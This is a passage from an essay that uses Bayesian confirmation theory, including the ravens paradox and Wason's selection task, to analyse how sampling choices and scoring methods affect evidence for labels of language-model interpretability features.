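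So for the exclusivity claim, the assumption that Vranas found undefended holds automatically, and a silent non-Korean input really does confirm, with its ratio of 1.0005. The surprise is in the second row. A Korean input on which the feature fires, the counterpart of the black raven, has a probability of 0.0009 on both accounts, and so a ratio of 1. The hit contains two pieces of information that cancel. That the feature fired at all favours the rival, which predicts more firings, by a ratio of 0.64. That the text turned out to be Korean favours the claim by 1/0.64. For the exclusivity claim, then, a random hit is worth nothing and a random silence is worth a little. (Someone who deliberately picks out firings and reads them is running a different test, in which the first piece of information drops out.)

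For the coverage claim, a hit is stronger evidence than a silent input, as in the usual ranking. Suppose the claim is that the feature fires on all Korean text, the rival is that it fires on 90% of it, and under both it fires on nothing else. A hit then has a ratio of 1/0.9, or about 1.11. A silent non-Korean input has a probability of 0.999 under both, so the ratio is exactly 1 whether there is one such input or a million.

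The coverage case also shows how delicate the third assumption is. The share of silent inputs is 99.9% if the claim is true and 99.91% if the rival is true, and that small gap is enough to remove the white shoe's support entirely. Fitelson and Hawthorne make a related point about Vranas's proof. It shows that the two probabilities must be nearly equal, which is a much weaker condition than independence. Near equality guarantees that a white shoe counts for very little, but leaves open whether it counts for the hypothesis, against it, or not at all.

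### A weaker condition

Fitelson and Hawthorne set out to do without independence. They ask only whether a black raven supports the hypothesis more than a white shoe does, and they find a condition that is both necessary and sufficient. It uses three quantities:

- *p* is the share of ravens that are black if the hypothesis is false.
- *q* is the number of non-black things per raven if the hypothesis is false.
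- *r* is the number of non-black things per raven if the hypothesis is true.

Dividing the likelihood ratio of a black raven by that of a non-black non-raven gives

$$\frac{q - (1 - p)}{p\,r}.$$

When this is above 1, the black raven is the better evidence. For real ravens, *q* and *r* are enormous and presumably almost equal, so the result is close to 1/*p*. If 95% of ravens would be black on the rival hypothesis, the likelihood ratio for one black raven is only about 1.05 times that for one white shoe. But the advantage compounds, so the likelihood ratio for a hundred black ravens is 169 times that for a hundred white shoes. With *p* at 90%, it is 37,649 times.

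The condition holds for the coverage claim, where *p* is the rival's coverage rate, 0.9, and *q* and *r* are the numbers of silent inputs per Korean input, 999.1 and 999. The formula gives 1.11, which matches the ratio for a hit. A hundred Korean inputs that all make the feature fire therefore favour full coverage over 90% coverage by 37,649 to 1. Adding a hundred recipes on which the feature is silent doesn't change that ratio.

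The condition fails for the exclusivity claim. Here *p* is the rival's exclusivity rate, 0.643, and *q* and *r* are the numbers of non-Korean inputs per firing, about 714 and 1,110. These are far from equal because the two accounts disagree about how often the feature fires. The formula gives 0.9995, just below 1, so a random silence is very slightly stronger evidence than a random hit. Fitelson and Hawthorne's theorem covers both cases correctly, but the conclusion that a black raven is the stronger evidence relies on *q* and *r* being about the same size, which holds for ravens but not for everything we might test.

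### When a hit counts against the claim

A hit can count against a claim, as the narrow and leaky accounts of a feature showed. *The White Shoe Is a Red Herring* (Good, 1967) uses the same numbers as those accounts, but for crows in two possible worlds. The first world has 100 black crows, and the second has 1,000 black crows and a white one. Drawing a black crow at random from all the birds favors the second world, where not all crows are black, by a factor of about 10.

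To explain why the result surprises us, Good splits the observation in two. The weight of "it is a black crow" is the weight of "it is a crow" plus the weight of "it is black, given that it is a crow". (The weights add because they are logarithms of likelihood ratios, which multiply.) Only the second part has to be positive. In his example the first part is strongly negative, because crows are much more common in the second world, and it outweighs the positive part.

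In a more realistic case for features, a colleague has logged a feature's firings but forgotten to note which of two thresholds they used. At the high threshold, the feature fires on 10% of Korean text and on nothing else. At the low threshold, it fires on 90% of Korean text and on half of all Japanese text. We are testing a weakened form of the detector claim, that the logged feature fires on 10% of Korean text and on nothing else. We draw one input at random from the log, and it is a Korean headline on which the feature fired.

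The chance of this hit, a firing on Korean text, was one in 10,000 at the high threshold and nine in 10,000 at the low one, so it counts against the claim by nine to one. Good's split divides that ratio into two factors. A firing of any kind is about 14 times as probable at the low threshold, which counts against the claim, and learning that the text was Korean favours the claim by a ratio of only 1.56. Offsetting this one hit would take about 4,400 silent non-Korean inputs.

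Such cases can't arise for the full detector claim, that the feature fires on every Korean input, as long as we know how common Korean text is. No feature can fire on more Korean text than all of it, so no rival hypothesis can make a random hit more probable. Such cases can arise when the prevalence is in doubt, as the number of crows was for Good. They can also arise for the weaker claims that researchers actually defend, which allow for the feature missing part of the concept.

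In *The White Shoe* (1967), Hempel replied that Good's example did not address the principle that instances confirm. That principle was about a sentence such as "*c* is a crow and *c* is black" taken with no other information, and Good had added a great deal of information about the two worlds. Fitelson and Hawthorne accept this as a fair reading of what Hempel meant. They are unimpressed by Good's later attempt to answer Hempel without background information, in which he imagined an infinitely intelligent newborn baby working out its expectations about crows. But they report that Maher eventually found a counterexample that uses no background information, even for natural kinds.

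In any case, the reply concedes too much to be useful to someone testing a feature. Any researcher doing so already knows that features fire rarely, that Korean text exists, and roughly how much of it the data contain. An account of evidence that applies only when we disregard such knowledge cannot be used to work out how much evidence a given firing provides.

### Rinard: keep one assumption and drop the other

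The standard answer has the awkward consequence, noticed by several Bayesians, that a black shoe is evidence against all ravens being black. Rinard, in *A New Bayesian Solution to the Paradox of the Ravens* (2014), shows why. Before we learn anything, we give some small probability to drawing a non-black raven. If we then suppose that all ravens are black, that probability has to go somewhere else. The second assumption, that the share of ravens stays fixed, requires all of it to go to black ravens. The third, that the share of non-black things stays fixed, requires all of it to go to non-black non-ravens. Both assumptions can hold only if black non-ravens lose an equal amount, which makes drawing a black shoe less probable if all ravens are black.

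Vranas doesn't think this is a problem, since the black shoe's effect is as tiny as the white shoe's. Rinard thinks it replaces one absurdity with another. She instead keeps the second assumption and rejects the third. If all the probability of a non-black raven moves to black ravens, then a black raven confirms the hypothesis and shoes of every colour are neutral, which is what most people thought at first.

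Rinard treats the two assumptions differently because of how we form estimates. To estimate the number of black things, we would naturally go through kinds of thing, such as chairs, mushrooms and ravens, and ask how many of each are black. Learning that all ravens are black would raise that estimate slightly. Nobody would estimate the number of ravens by going through the colours and asking what share of the things of each colour are ravens. She attributes this difference to "raven" being a more natural kind than "black". Unlike Quine, she doesn't forbid unnatural predicates, and her argument depends only on which of the two is more natural.

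For coverage, her solution gives the same result as the calculation. A silent recipe is neutral because "Korean text" is a more natural kind than "input that makes this feature fire". We don't need the metaphysics to see this, since the number of Korean inputs is fixed before the network runs. Her solution doesn't cover the exclusivity claim, because the subject of that claim is the less natural of the two predicates.

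It does fit one of the exceptions she allows. Suppose we know that all ravens in the temperate zones are black, and that the only other candidates are some white Arctic birds, which may be ravens or crows. All ravens are black if and only if the Arctic birds are crows. Observing a black raven is then neutral, because there are equally many black ravens either way. Observing a non-black non-raven confirms that all ravens are black, because there are more non-black non-ravens if the Arctic birds are crows. The Korean-text feature has the same structure. We know how it behaves on Korean text, but not whether it also fires on the Japanese inputs. This is why hits are neutral there and silent inputs confirm the claim that the feature detects Korean text.

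### Karmon: what do all the white shoes add up to?

All of these accounts compare a single raven with a single shoe. Karmon objects that this is the wrong comparison and concludes that Bayesian approaches "don't even begin to solve" the paradox. He argues that a proper solution must also show that *all* the non-black non-ravens we see together provide negligible evidence compared with all the black ravens we see. On the standard account, a white shoe counts for so little because non-black things are so numerous, which also ensures that we see a great many of them. *The Raven and the Bayesian* had already objected in 2004 that a great number of non-black non-ravens would substantially confirm the hypothesis.

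Karmon calculates the totals by adding logarithms of likelihood ratios. As before, *p* is the share of ravens that would be black if not all of them were. Under the three standard assumptions, one black raven contributes ln(1/*p*), and the non-black non-ravens that we expect to see for each black raven together contribute about 1 − *p*. If *p* is 50%, these contributions are 0.69 and 0.5, so the non-black non-ravens contribute 72% as much as the black ravens. If *p* is 90%, they contribute 95% as much.

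The total would fall below 1% of what the ravens contribute only if *p* were smaller than the chance of winning a lottery six times in a row. We would have to be practically certain in advance that if not all ravens are black, then none are. That would be an odd belief about ravens, and we would need to believe the same about parrots, oranges and every other subject of a generalisation.

He illustrates the problem by imagining that his grandmother never saw a raven. She had lived much longer than he had and seen many more non-black things, so she could have had better evidence than he did that all ravens are black.

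Giving up the three assumptions does not help much. Karmon shows that anyone who wants the shoe to give some support, but wants the support from one shoe and from all shoes together to be negligible, needs absurdly precise prior probabilities. In one of his examples, there are 1,000 non-black non-ravens per black raven if the hypothesis is true. There must then be between 9,999.77 and 10,000 per black raven if it is false. He concludes that the shoe must give exactly zero support, and that statistical considerations cannot explain why. Rinard's solution does reach zero, but Karmon attributes that to its use of natural kinds.

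The arithmetic is correct, but the grandmother example is less of a problem than it seems, because she also saw black objects that aren't ravens, such as shoes. If all ravens are in fact black, and one object in a million is a raven as before, we expect a million random draws to include one black raven, which doubles the odds on the hypothesis. We also expect 500,000 non-black non-ravens, which together multiply the odds by 1.65, and 499,999 black non-ravens, which multiply them by 0.61. The last two factors cancel almost exactly. Karmon remarks in a footnote that the black non-ravens add up to substantial evidence against the hypothesis, but he doesn't weigh this against the evidence for it from the non-black ones. When the two are combined, the grandmother learns practically nothing about ravens from a lifetime of looking at other things of all colours.

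This answers the indoor ornithology objection to the standard account, but only by relying on a result about black shoes that Rinard found absurd. It doesn't refute Karmon's narrower point that the non-black non-ravens, considered alone, provide a large total amount of support.

### What Karmon's argument changes for features

This cancellation does not occur for the exclusivity claim. Between the Korean-only claim and the Japanese rival, hits and missed cases have a ratio of 1, and a false alarm refutes the claim. As long as no false alarm turns up, all the evidence from random text comes from the silent inputs, so Karmon's requirement that their total be negligible fails completely.

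There is no paradox here, because the exclusivity claim is partly about non-Korean text, and each unread input might have been a Japanese page on which the feature fired. A reviewer gave Karmon a similar example, in which someone who has lived in Beijing all their life without seeing a raven has strong evidence that ravens don't live there. Karmon doesn't fully agree, and treats such cases as a matter of biased sampling. But the claim that a feature never fires outside Korean text is much like the claim that ravens never live in Beijing, and many random inputs on which the feature doesn't fire support it in the ordinary way. His conclusion that the weight must be zero is too strong for this half of the detector claim.

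Zero is the right answer for the coverage half, at least when the feature's behaviour on other text is no evidence about its behaviour on Korean. It is also a more useful answer than "negligible". If each silent input added a negligible amount of support for coverage, a researcher could reasonably hope that three million tokens would add up to something, but they add nothing if each is worth zero.

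Silence does bear on coverage in one common situation, when we already know the total number of firings, and Karmon's sums then apply directly. Suppose a log shows that a feature fired on 1,000 of a million inputs. We know that 1,000 of the inputs are Korean, but not which inputs made the feature fire. One hypothesis is that all the firings were on Korean text, and the rival is that 900 were on Korean text and 100 on other text. Each silent non-Korean input then makes the first hypothesis slightly more likely.

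One such input has a ratio of about 1.0001, and a hit has a ratio of 1.11. In 1,000 random draws we expect one Korean input and 999 others. If the claim is true, the feature is silent on all 999, and those silences together have a ratio of about 1.105, which is 95% of the weight of the hit on Karmon's logarithmic scale. They have this weight only because the total is known. Without a known total, a feature could be silent on all 999 and still miss most Korean text.

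## How the way inputs are picked decides what they test

Hempel thought that the white shoe seems irrelevant to ravens because we already know it isn't a raven before we check its colour. His example was the law that all sodium salts burn yellow. Suppose someone holds pure ice in a colourless flame, and the flame does not turn yellow. The ice is neither a sodium salt nor a thing that burns yellow, so under the equivalence condition it confirms the law, which seems absurd. Now suppose someone holds an unknown substance in the flame, sees no yellow, and then a chemical analysis shows that it contains no sodium salt. Most people would count this in the law's favour, because the analysis could have found sodium.

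Both experiments end with the same two facts about the sample. But we knew beforehand that ice contains no sodium salt, so neither flame colour could have contradicted the law. If the flame stays colourless, the law implies that the sample contains no sodium salt, which we already knew. If it turns yellow, the result is still consistent with the law, which allows other things to burn yellow too.

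For the coverage claim, the cake recipe is like the ice. If a researcher picks the recipe because it is in English and then runs the network on it, no result can refute the claim that the feature fires on all Korean text. But if the feature fires on the recipe, that refutes the exclusivity claim.

Hempel concluded that the paradox was an illusion. He asked readers to adopt the "methodological fiction" that the report they are given is all the relevant evidence they have. Under that fiction, the ice does confirm the law. His explanation is more useful than the fiction for planning a test, because it shows that prior knowledge can make a test worthless.

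Fitelson objects that Hempel's formal theory can't express this explanation. Under the satisfaction criterion, evidence directly confirms a hypothesis by entailing its development, and adding a premise never undoes an entailment. So if "it did not burn yellow and is not a sodium salt" confirms the law, it still does when we add "and we knew it was ice". Hempel said the observation counts as evidence only if we didn't already know the object was ice, but under his theory it confirms the law either way. Fitelson and Hawthorne suspect that he missed the contradiction because he sometimes said that objects confirm a hypothesis and sometimes that statements do.

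Probability theory can express the difference. Write *H* for the raven hypothesis, *N* for "this is not a raven" and *W* for "this is not black". The two questions are then

$$P(H \mid N, W) > P(H)\,? \qquad \text{and} \qquad P(H \mid N, W) > P(H \mid N)\,?$$

Learning that an object is not a raven and learning its colour can together support the hypothesis that all ravens are black, even if the colour adds no support once we know that the object is not a raven.

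### Four ways to draw a sample

A researcher can start from what the text contains or from what the feature does, and then check the other. That gives four procedures:

- **Reading firings:** take inputs on which the feature fires, and check whether they contain the concept.
- **Running concept inputs:** take inputs that contain the concept, and check whether the feature fires.
- **Running other inputs:** take inputs without the concept, and check whether the feature fires.
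- **Reading silent inputs:** take inputs on which the feature is silent, and check whether they contain the concept.

Each procedure can produce only two of the four possible results. A researcher who reads firings can find hits and false alarms but never a missed case, so they could refute the exclusivity claim but not the coverage claim, however many firings they read.

The table adds a likelihood ratio for one result that fits the claim, measured against the same rival hypotheses as before. The rival to exclusivity is that the feature also fires on half of all Japanese text, and the rival to coverage is that it fires on only 90% of Korean text.

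| Procedure | Could refute | Could not refute | Ratio for exclusivity | Ratio for coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading firings | exclusivity | coverage | 1.56 | 1 |
| Running Korean inputs | coverage | exclusivity | 1 | 1.11 |
| Running non-Korean inputs | exclusivity | coverage | 1.0005 | 1 |
| Reading silent inputs | coverage | exclusivity | 1.00000005 | 1.0001 |

The same Korean headline, with the same activation, can therefore support different claims, depending on how the researcher found it. If they found it among the firings, it supports only exclusivity, with a ratio of 1.56. If they took it from a Korean newspaper and then ran the network, it supports only coverage, with a ratio of 1.11. A file of 1,000 hits is hard to interpret unless it records how someone found them.

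Fitelson and Hawthorne describe the same pattern for ravens in a footnote. If we know that something is a raven, finding that it isn't black refutes the hypothesis, as does finding that something we know isn't black is a raven. If we know it isn't a raven, or know it is black, nothing else we learn about its species or colour can refute the hypothesis. They suggest that Hempel may have had something like this in mind, but add that it would not remove the contradiction in his theory.

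A procedure that can't refute a claim may still provide some evidence about it. Reading silent inputs can't refute exclusivity, but its likelihood ratio is not exactly 1, though the difference is far too small to use. If the feature also fires on Japanese, there are slightly fewer silent inputs, so the Korean texts it misses make up a slightly larger share of them.

### A hundred firings or 108,000 silences

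How much can a run of successes establish? Suppose each trial fails with probability *p*, and *n* independent trials all succeed. The chance of such a run is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest failure rate that the run leaves plausible:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

By the *rule of three*, if there are no failures in *n* trials, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The confidence level describes the method. If the true rate were 3/*n* or higher, a run without failures would occur at most about one time in 20. Such a run therefore favors a claim that rules out failures over a rival with a failure rate of 3/*n* by a likelihood ratio of about 20.

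Suppose a researcher reads 100 randomly chosen firings of the Korean-text feature, and all 100 are on Korean text. The exclusivity rate, the share of all the feature's firings that are on Korean text, is then above about 97%. If one of the 100 had been on Japanese text, the lower bound would have been about 95%.

To reach the same bound by running non-Korean inputs, the researcher has to show that the false-alarm rate is low enough. In a million inputs, the feature fires on 900 Korean texts, so an exclusivity rate of 97% allows about 28 false alarms, or about one in 36,000 non-Korean inputs. By the rule of three, the researcher can rule out a higher rate by running about 108,000 non-Korean inputs and finding that the feature fires on none of them.

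The gap is also large for the Japanese rival. Seven randomly drawn firings, all Korean, favour the claim over that rival by about 22 to 1, slightly more than the 5,990 silent inputs did.

Coverage works the same way. If a feature fires on all of 100 randomly drawn Korean inputs, its coverage rate is above 97%. Showing the same thing from inputs on which the feature does not fire would require reading about 100,000 of them and finding no Korean. So many are needed because, if the feature misses 3% of Korean text, the missed texts make up only about 30 of every million inputs.

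Checking only inputs that make the feature fire means someone has to judge the content of just 100 inputs, but it doesn't save any computing. The feature fires on Korean text about nine times in 10,000 inputs, so the network has to process about 111,000 inputs to produce 100 firings, roughly as much text as the other method uses.

### Running the network is cheap, and reading is not

Passing an input through a network once gives the activations of all its neurons, but a person or another model has to judge whether the input contains a concept, and has to do so again for each new concept. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) estimates that, for image networks, checking a single explanation of one neuron would cost about $600 if three paid raters judged every image in the test set. The researchers cut that cost about 150-fold by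 showing raters the most informative images more often, using weights to correct for this, and combining the ratings with Bayes' theorem.

Mistakes by raters make the problem worse. Oikarinen and colleagues had nine raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, label each of 300 images for neurons with clear concepts, such as lizards. About 13% of the individual ratings were wrong. If raters were wrong equally often on text, a rater who read all 999,100 inputs in a million on which the Korean-text feature was inactive would mark about 130,000 of them as Korean. Only 87 of those would be Korean text that the feature had missed.

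More raters help less than one might expect. If a concept occurs in one input in 1,000, each rater errs 13% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, then a randomly drawn input that three raters all say contains the concept has only a 23% chance of containing it. If the raters tend to make mistakes on the same inputs, the third opinion adds even less.

The rater's mistakes are much easier to correct when reading the feature's firings. If all 900 firings are on Korean text, the rater will wrongly mark about 117 as something else, and someone can reread those in an afternoon. For Korean, a short program that recognises the script would do most of the labelling. No such program exists for a concept like "harmful request", so the difference in effort between the procedures can decide which claims anyone tests.

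### The strongest firings are not a random sample

The bound of 97% holds only if the researcher draws the firings at random, but people usually read the inputs with the highest activations. Twenty randomly drawn firings, all on the concept, would put the exclusivity rate above about 86%. The 20 strongest firings give no such bound, because activation strength is often related to content. For Bricken and colleagues' Arabic feature, about 19% of all firings are on other text, compared with only about 2% of those with an activation above 5.

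Reading only the strongest firings amounts to raising the threshold and then testing exclusivity. Oikarinen and colleagues show this formally in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. They convert activations to ones and zeros, counting only the highest as active, so the usual human rating of top examples becomes the share of active inputs that contain the concept. This is a legitimate measure, and it supports the claim "when this feature fires strongly, the text is Korean", but feature labels rarely specify that they apply only to strong firings.

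The choice of sample can also favour one kind of explanation over another. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) compares explanations written from two sets of examples. One set has five of a neuron's 20 strongest inputs, and the other has five inputs drawn at random from 23,000 pairs of images and texts. For neurons that respond to text, the explanations written from strong examples score 0.240, against 0.149 for the others. But the test uses another five of the same 20 strongest inputs. An explanation that fits the top 20 and nothing else would do well on it, so the result doesn't show which explanations better describe the neuron's behaviour on the other 22,980 pairs. (Some scoring methods mix top examples with random ones, which is called top-and-random sampling.)

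An older experiment shows how far top examples can mislead. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues ran 624,712 sentences from four datasets through BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. For a given neuron, they looked at the ten sentences in each dataset that activated it most strongly.

The Quora sentences that most activated neuron 221 in the last layer were questions about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, the top sentences were about events and began with a date, such as "On 15 September 1940". In a collection of novels, they described characters taking something out of a pocket or a briefcase. Three people who each saw only one of these datasets could have confidently given the neuron three unrelated labels.

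Neuron 221 was not unusual. Pairs of annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether they were top examples or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top examples for neurons, but in only 14% of the random sets. On average, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues also tested random directions, which are arbitrary weighted combinations of neurons. Both annotators found a pattern in 82% of the sets of top examples for these directions.

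The paper gives three causes. First, each dataset occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, so the sentences furthest along any direction come from a different part of that space in each dataset. Second, nearby sentences tend to be about similar things, so the top ten often share a topic whether or not the direction represents it. Third, annotators differ in how readily they see patterns. One found 23 patterns in 40 directions, while another found 40 in 25.

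BERT's neurons may still be meaningful despite this result. Bolukbasi and colleagues also counted how often common words appeared at different activation levels, and found some whose frequency rose or fell steadily with a neuron's activation in all four datasets. Finding these words required the full range of activations, and the top ten sentences would probably not have revealed them. The experiment also predates the use of sparse autoencoders on language models, and its random directions were not trained to be interpretable. Still, anyone who reads only the top examples from one dataset runs the same risk with a newer kind of feature, because a theme those examples share may reflect the dataset more than the feature.

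### Wason's four cards

Psychologists have studied how people choose what to check since 1966, when Peter Wason introduced the *selection task*. Four cards show A, K, 2 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants say which cards they would turn over to test the rule that any card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Wason's answer was A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule.

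Few people choose those two cards. *A Rational Analysis of the Selection Task as Optimal Data Selection* (Oaksford and Chater, 1994) reports that 46% of participants chose A and 2, 33% chose A alone, and only 4% chose A and 7. But according to *50 years of the selection task*, which covers 228 experiments, participants who received feedback on their choices switched towards cards that could be counterexamples.

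If we replace "vowel" with "Korean" and "even number" with "fires", the rule becomes the coverage claim. The cards that could refute it are the A, a Korean input that the researcher hasn't yet run, and the 7, a silent input that they haven't yet read. The exclusivity claim, "if it fires, the text is Korean", could be refuted by the other two, the unread firing (2) and the untested non-Korean input (K). All four cards matter for the two-way detector claim, since each could reveal a missed case or a false alarm.

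But a claim about a feature covers a whole deck of inputs, while Wason's puzzle has only four cards. A researcher can choose which kinds of card to keep drawing, and A cards and 2 cards are enough to test both halves of the claim. So the most popular answer to Wason's puzzle, though wrong for his rule, is a good way to test a claim that a feature detects a rare concept.

*Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, a 1987 paper by Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha, defines *positive testing* as examining cases in which people expect the property they are studying, or cases in which it is known to be present. Klayman and Ha argued that positive tests can refute a hypothesis, and that they are often the best way to do so when the property is rare. This is true even though the habit looks like confirmation bias, which Nickerson describes as unwitting selectivity in acquiring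 and using evidence.

Suppose that a feature fires exactly as often as the concept occurs, on a share *p* of all inputs. It must then produce as many false alarms as missed cases. The missed cases all fall among the few inputs that contain the concept, while the false alarms are spread over the many that don't. An input with the concept is therefore (1 − *p*)/*p* times as likely to show an error as an input without it. If the concept occurs in one input in 1,000, it is 999 times as likely.

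Klayman and Ha also described when positive testing fails. Suppose someone labels a feature "Korean" when it fires on all East Asian text. Korean inputs will make it fire every time, so testing more of them will never expose the mistake. Reading a random sample of its firings would soon turn up Chinese or Japanese text and show that the label is too narrow. Klayman and Ha count both methods as positive tests.

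Oaksford and Chater used rarity to defend the participants in Wason's experiments. They assumed that people want to reduce their uncertainty about whether the rule holds or letters and numbers are unrelated, and calculated how much information each card should provide on average. The K card provides none. If vowels and even numbers are both rare, the A card provides the most, followed by the 2 and then the 7, which matches the order in which people tend to choose them. They argued that everyday rules are mostly about rare things. To find out whether eating tripe makes people sick, it makes sense to ask tripe eaters and sick people, but asking everyone who feels well would waste time.

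We can apply their model to a feature. Suppose that one input in 1,000 is Korean, that the feature fires on one in 1,000 of the other inputs, and that the two hypotheses start out equally likely. Checking whether the feature fires on a Korean input then provides 0.99 bits of information on average, where one bit would settle the question. Checking whether an input that made the feature fire is Korean provides 0.31 bits, and checking one that didn't make it fire provides 0.0005.

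The 0.31 bits is consistent with the ratio of 1 for reading firings as a test of coverage, because the two figures involve different rival hypotheses. Oaksford and Chater's rival is that firing has nothing to do with Korean, and a single Korean text among the firings is strong evidence against that. Once a few hits have ruled it out, the remaining question is usually whether the feature fires on all Korean text or only some of it. If the feature has no false alarms, reading more firings won't help answer that question.

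Vindrola and Crupi (2024), in *Bayesians Too Should Follow Wason*, object to the defence of Wason's participants because nothing in the puzzle suggests that even numbers are rarer than odd ones. They set the probability of an even number to one half and varied the other parameters of Oaksford and Chater's model in small steps. In every setting they tried, turning the 7 card was more useful than turning the 2, as Wason had held. They accept that rarity may be a reasonable default assumption elsewhere, including for ravens. Their objection doesn't apply to features, because we can measure how rarely a feature activates, and most sparse autoencoder features are inactive on nearly all inputs.

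Fitelson and Hawthorne (2010), in *The Wason task(s) and the paradox of confirmation*, applied recent work on the ravens to the cards. Turning over the 7 and finding a consonant is like picking a non-black thing and finding that it is a shoe. Some models of the task assume that the share of vowels and the share of even numbers are each the same whether or not the rule is true. These assumptions correspond to the independence assumptions about ravens. As Vindrola and Crupi read them, Fitelson and Hawthorne would relax both assumptions, since a false rule might well come with more vowels or more odd numbers. They concluded that people's choices are harder to justify than one might have thought. For a feature, only the assumption about how often the feature fires needs relaxing.

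Oaksford and Chater point out that the visible faces of the cards could also be evidence if someone had dealt the cards at random, because an even number would be more likely to show if the rule were true. But the experimenter chose one card of each kind, so the visible faces are not evidence about the rule. Similarly, a researcher who asks for 100 firings learns nothing from seeing that all 100 fired. The total number of firings in the text is separate evidence, since it would be higher under the rival Japanese hypothesis, and keeping that count takes no extra work.

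## What scoring methods do with silent inputs

Researchers use language models to test feature labels as well as to write them. The result of an automated test still depends on the choice of inputs and on how much credit a label gets for correctly predicting that the feature will be silent. Some widely used scores give so much credit for these predictions that a plainly wrong label for a rare concept can still score well.

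### How a language model scores an explanation

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the usual procedure at OpenAI. They applied it to GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. For each neuron, the procedure takes three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads passages on which the neuron fires strongly, along with the activation on each token, and writes a short explanation.
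2. GPT-4 reads only the explanation and some other passages, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token.
3. A program calculates the correlation between the predicted and the real activations, which is the explanation's score.

*Autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* applies the procedure to directions instead of neurons and gives an example of the second step. If the explanation is "legal terminology" and the passage is "the lawyer went to the court", the model might predict 10 for "lawyer", 8 for "court" and 0 for the rest.

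The correlation is 1 if the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the real activations, and about 0 if the two are unrelated. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) lists the scores of the first five features in one sparse autoencoder. The label "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11.

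Bills and colleagues ran 50,000 passages through the model and used the 20 that activated each neuron most strongly to write its explanation. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in *Automated Interpretability* that random passages alone make a poor test because neurons fire rarely, so a small random sample may contain hardly any firings. If the neuron is silent on every token, its activation doesn't vary and the correlation is undefined. Bills and colleagues therefore also reported scores from top-and-random sampling, in which half of the test passages were among the neuron's strongest and the rest were random. These scores were higher than those from random passages alone.

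OpenAI's announcement *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reports scores for all 307,200 neurons. The vast majority of the explanations scored poorly, but more than 1,000 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8. According to OpenAI, such a score means that the explanation accounts for most of the neuron's "top-activating behavior". This claim covers only strong firings, so it leaves open how the neuron responds to other examples of the concept.

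### An audit of the highest scores

Huang and colleagues tested the best of these explanations as detector claims. They drew 300 neurons at random from the roughly 1,700 whose explanations scored at least 0.8, the top 0.6%. They looked for missed cases by having GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each neuron's explanation and write a sentence around each. They looked for false alarms by searching a large body of text for tokens on which the neuron fired and having GPT-3.5 judge whether those tokens fit the explanation. They also checked the sentences by hand and found more than 95% of them valid.

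On average, a neuron fired on 64% of the test sentences that fit its explanation, and 50% of its firings fit the explanation. Huang and colleagues combined these coverage and exclusivity rates into an *F1 score*, their harmonic mean, which is low if either rate is low. The average F1 score was 0.56. When they paired explanations with neurons at random, the score was zero, so GPT-4's explanations contained some information about the neurons. But the neuron for "days of the week" was silent on a sentence about Thursday and fired on one about Philadelphia, and the neuron for "color-related words" did not fire on "magenta".

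Among these 300 neurons, the correlation between GPT-4's score and the F1 score was −0.1. The audit shows that a score of 0.8 isn't evidence of high coverage or exclusivity, and that 0.95 is no safer than 0.8. It doesn't show that GPT-4's scores are worthless in general. All 300 neurons had scores between 0.8 and 1, and a correlation is usually weaker within such a narrow range than across the full one. Selection probably played a part too, because a score based on ten passages is noisy, and the top 0.6% of 307,200 neurons will include many whose ten passages happened to suit their explanations. The audit also counted any activation above zero as a firing, while GPT-4's score depends mostly on strong activations.

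### Why random passages rarely expose a broad label

Huang and colleagues explain with a simple example how a bad explanation can get a perfect score. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", and its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". If the two years are equally common in the test of the explanation, the coverage rate is only 50%. The scoring procedure uses five passages on which the neuron fires most strongly and five random ones. The five strongest all contain "2000", as the explanation predicts. The only thing that could expose the mistake is a passage with "2001" among the five random ones. If a share *n* of all passages contains "2001", the chance of this is

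$$1 - (1 - n)^5 \approx 5n.$$

If "2001" occurs in one passage in 1,000, five random passages have about a 0.5% chance of including it, so the explanation is not refuted 199 times out of 200. When the random passages contain neither year, the neuron is silent and the explanation correctly predicts silence. Like the silence on the cake recipe, these results would fit "the year 2000" equally well. A researcher would need about 3,000 random passages for a 95% chance of including "2001" at least once.

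The strongest passages can expose the opposite mistake, a label that is too narrow. If the explanation is "the year 2000" and the neuron also fires strongly on "2001", some of the top passages will probably contain "2001", and the prediction for them will be wrong. Top-and-random sampling is therefore fairly good at catching labels that are too narrow but very poor at catching ones that are too broad. EleutherAI, a research group that develops open-source scoring tools, makes the same point about a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" covers all the firings and can get a high correlation, although the feature is silent on most uses of the word. According to the list of contributions in Bills and colleagues, Leo Gao, one of the researchers on the original project, had already noticed that the explanations were too broad.

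Mixing the two kinds of passage also creates a correlation between predicted and actual activations whenever an explanation can tell the two kinds apart. *Autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* tested this scoring on the residual stream, the running total of activations that each layer of a language model reads and adds to. Ordinary neuron directions did as well there as features from a sparse autoencoder under top-and-random scoring, but the learned features did better when the test used only top passages or only random ones. Some neuron directions were strongly active throughout any passage that consisted mostly of numbers. An explanation like "numeric values, sequences, and lists" could separate those passages from random text, even though it didn't predict which tokens within a passage had higher activations.

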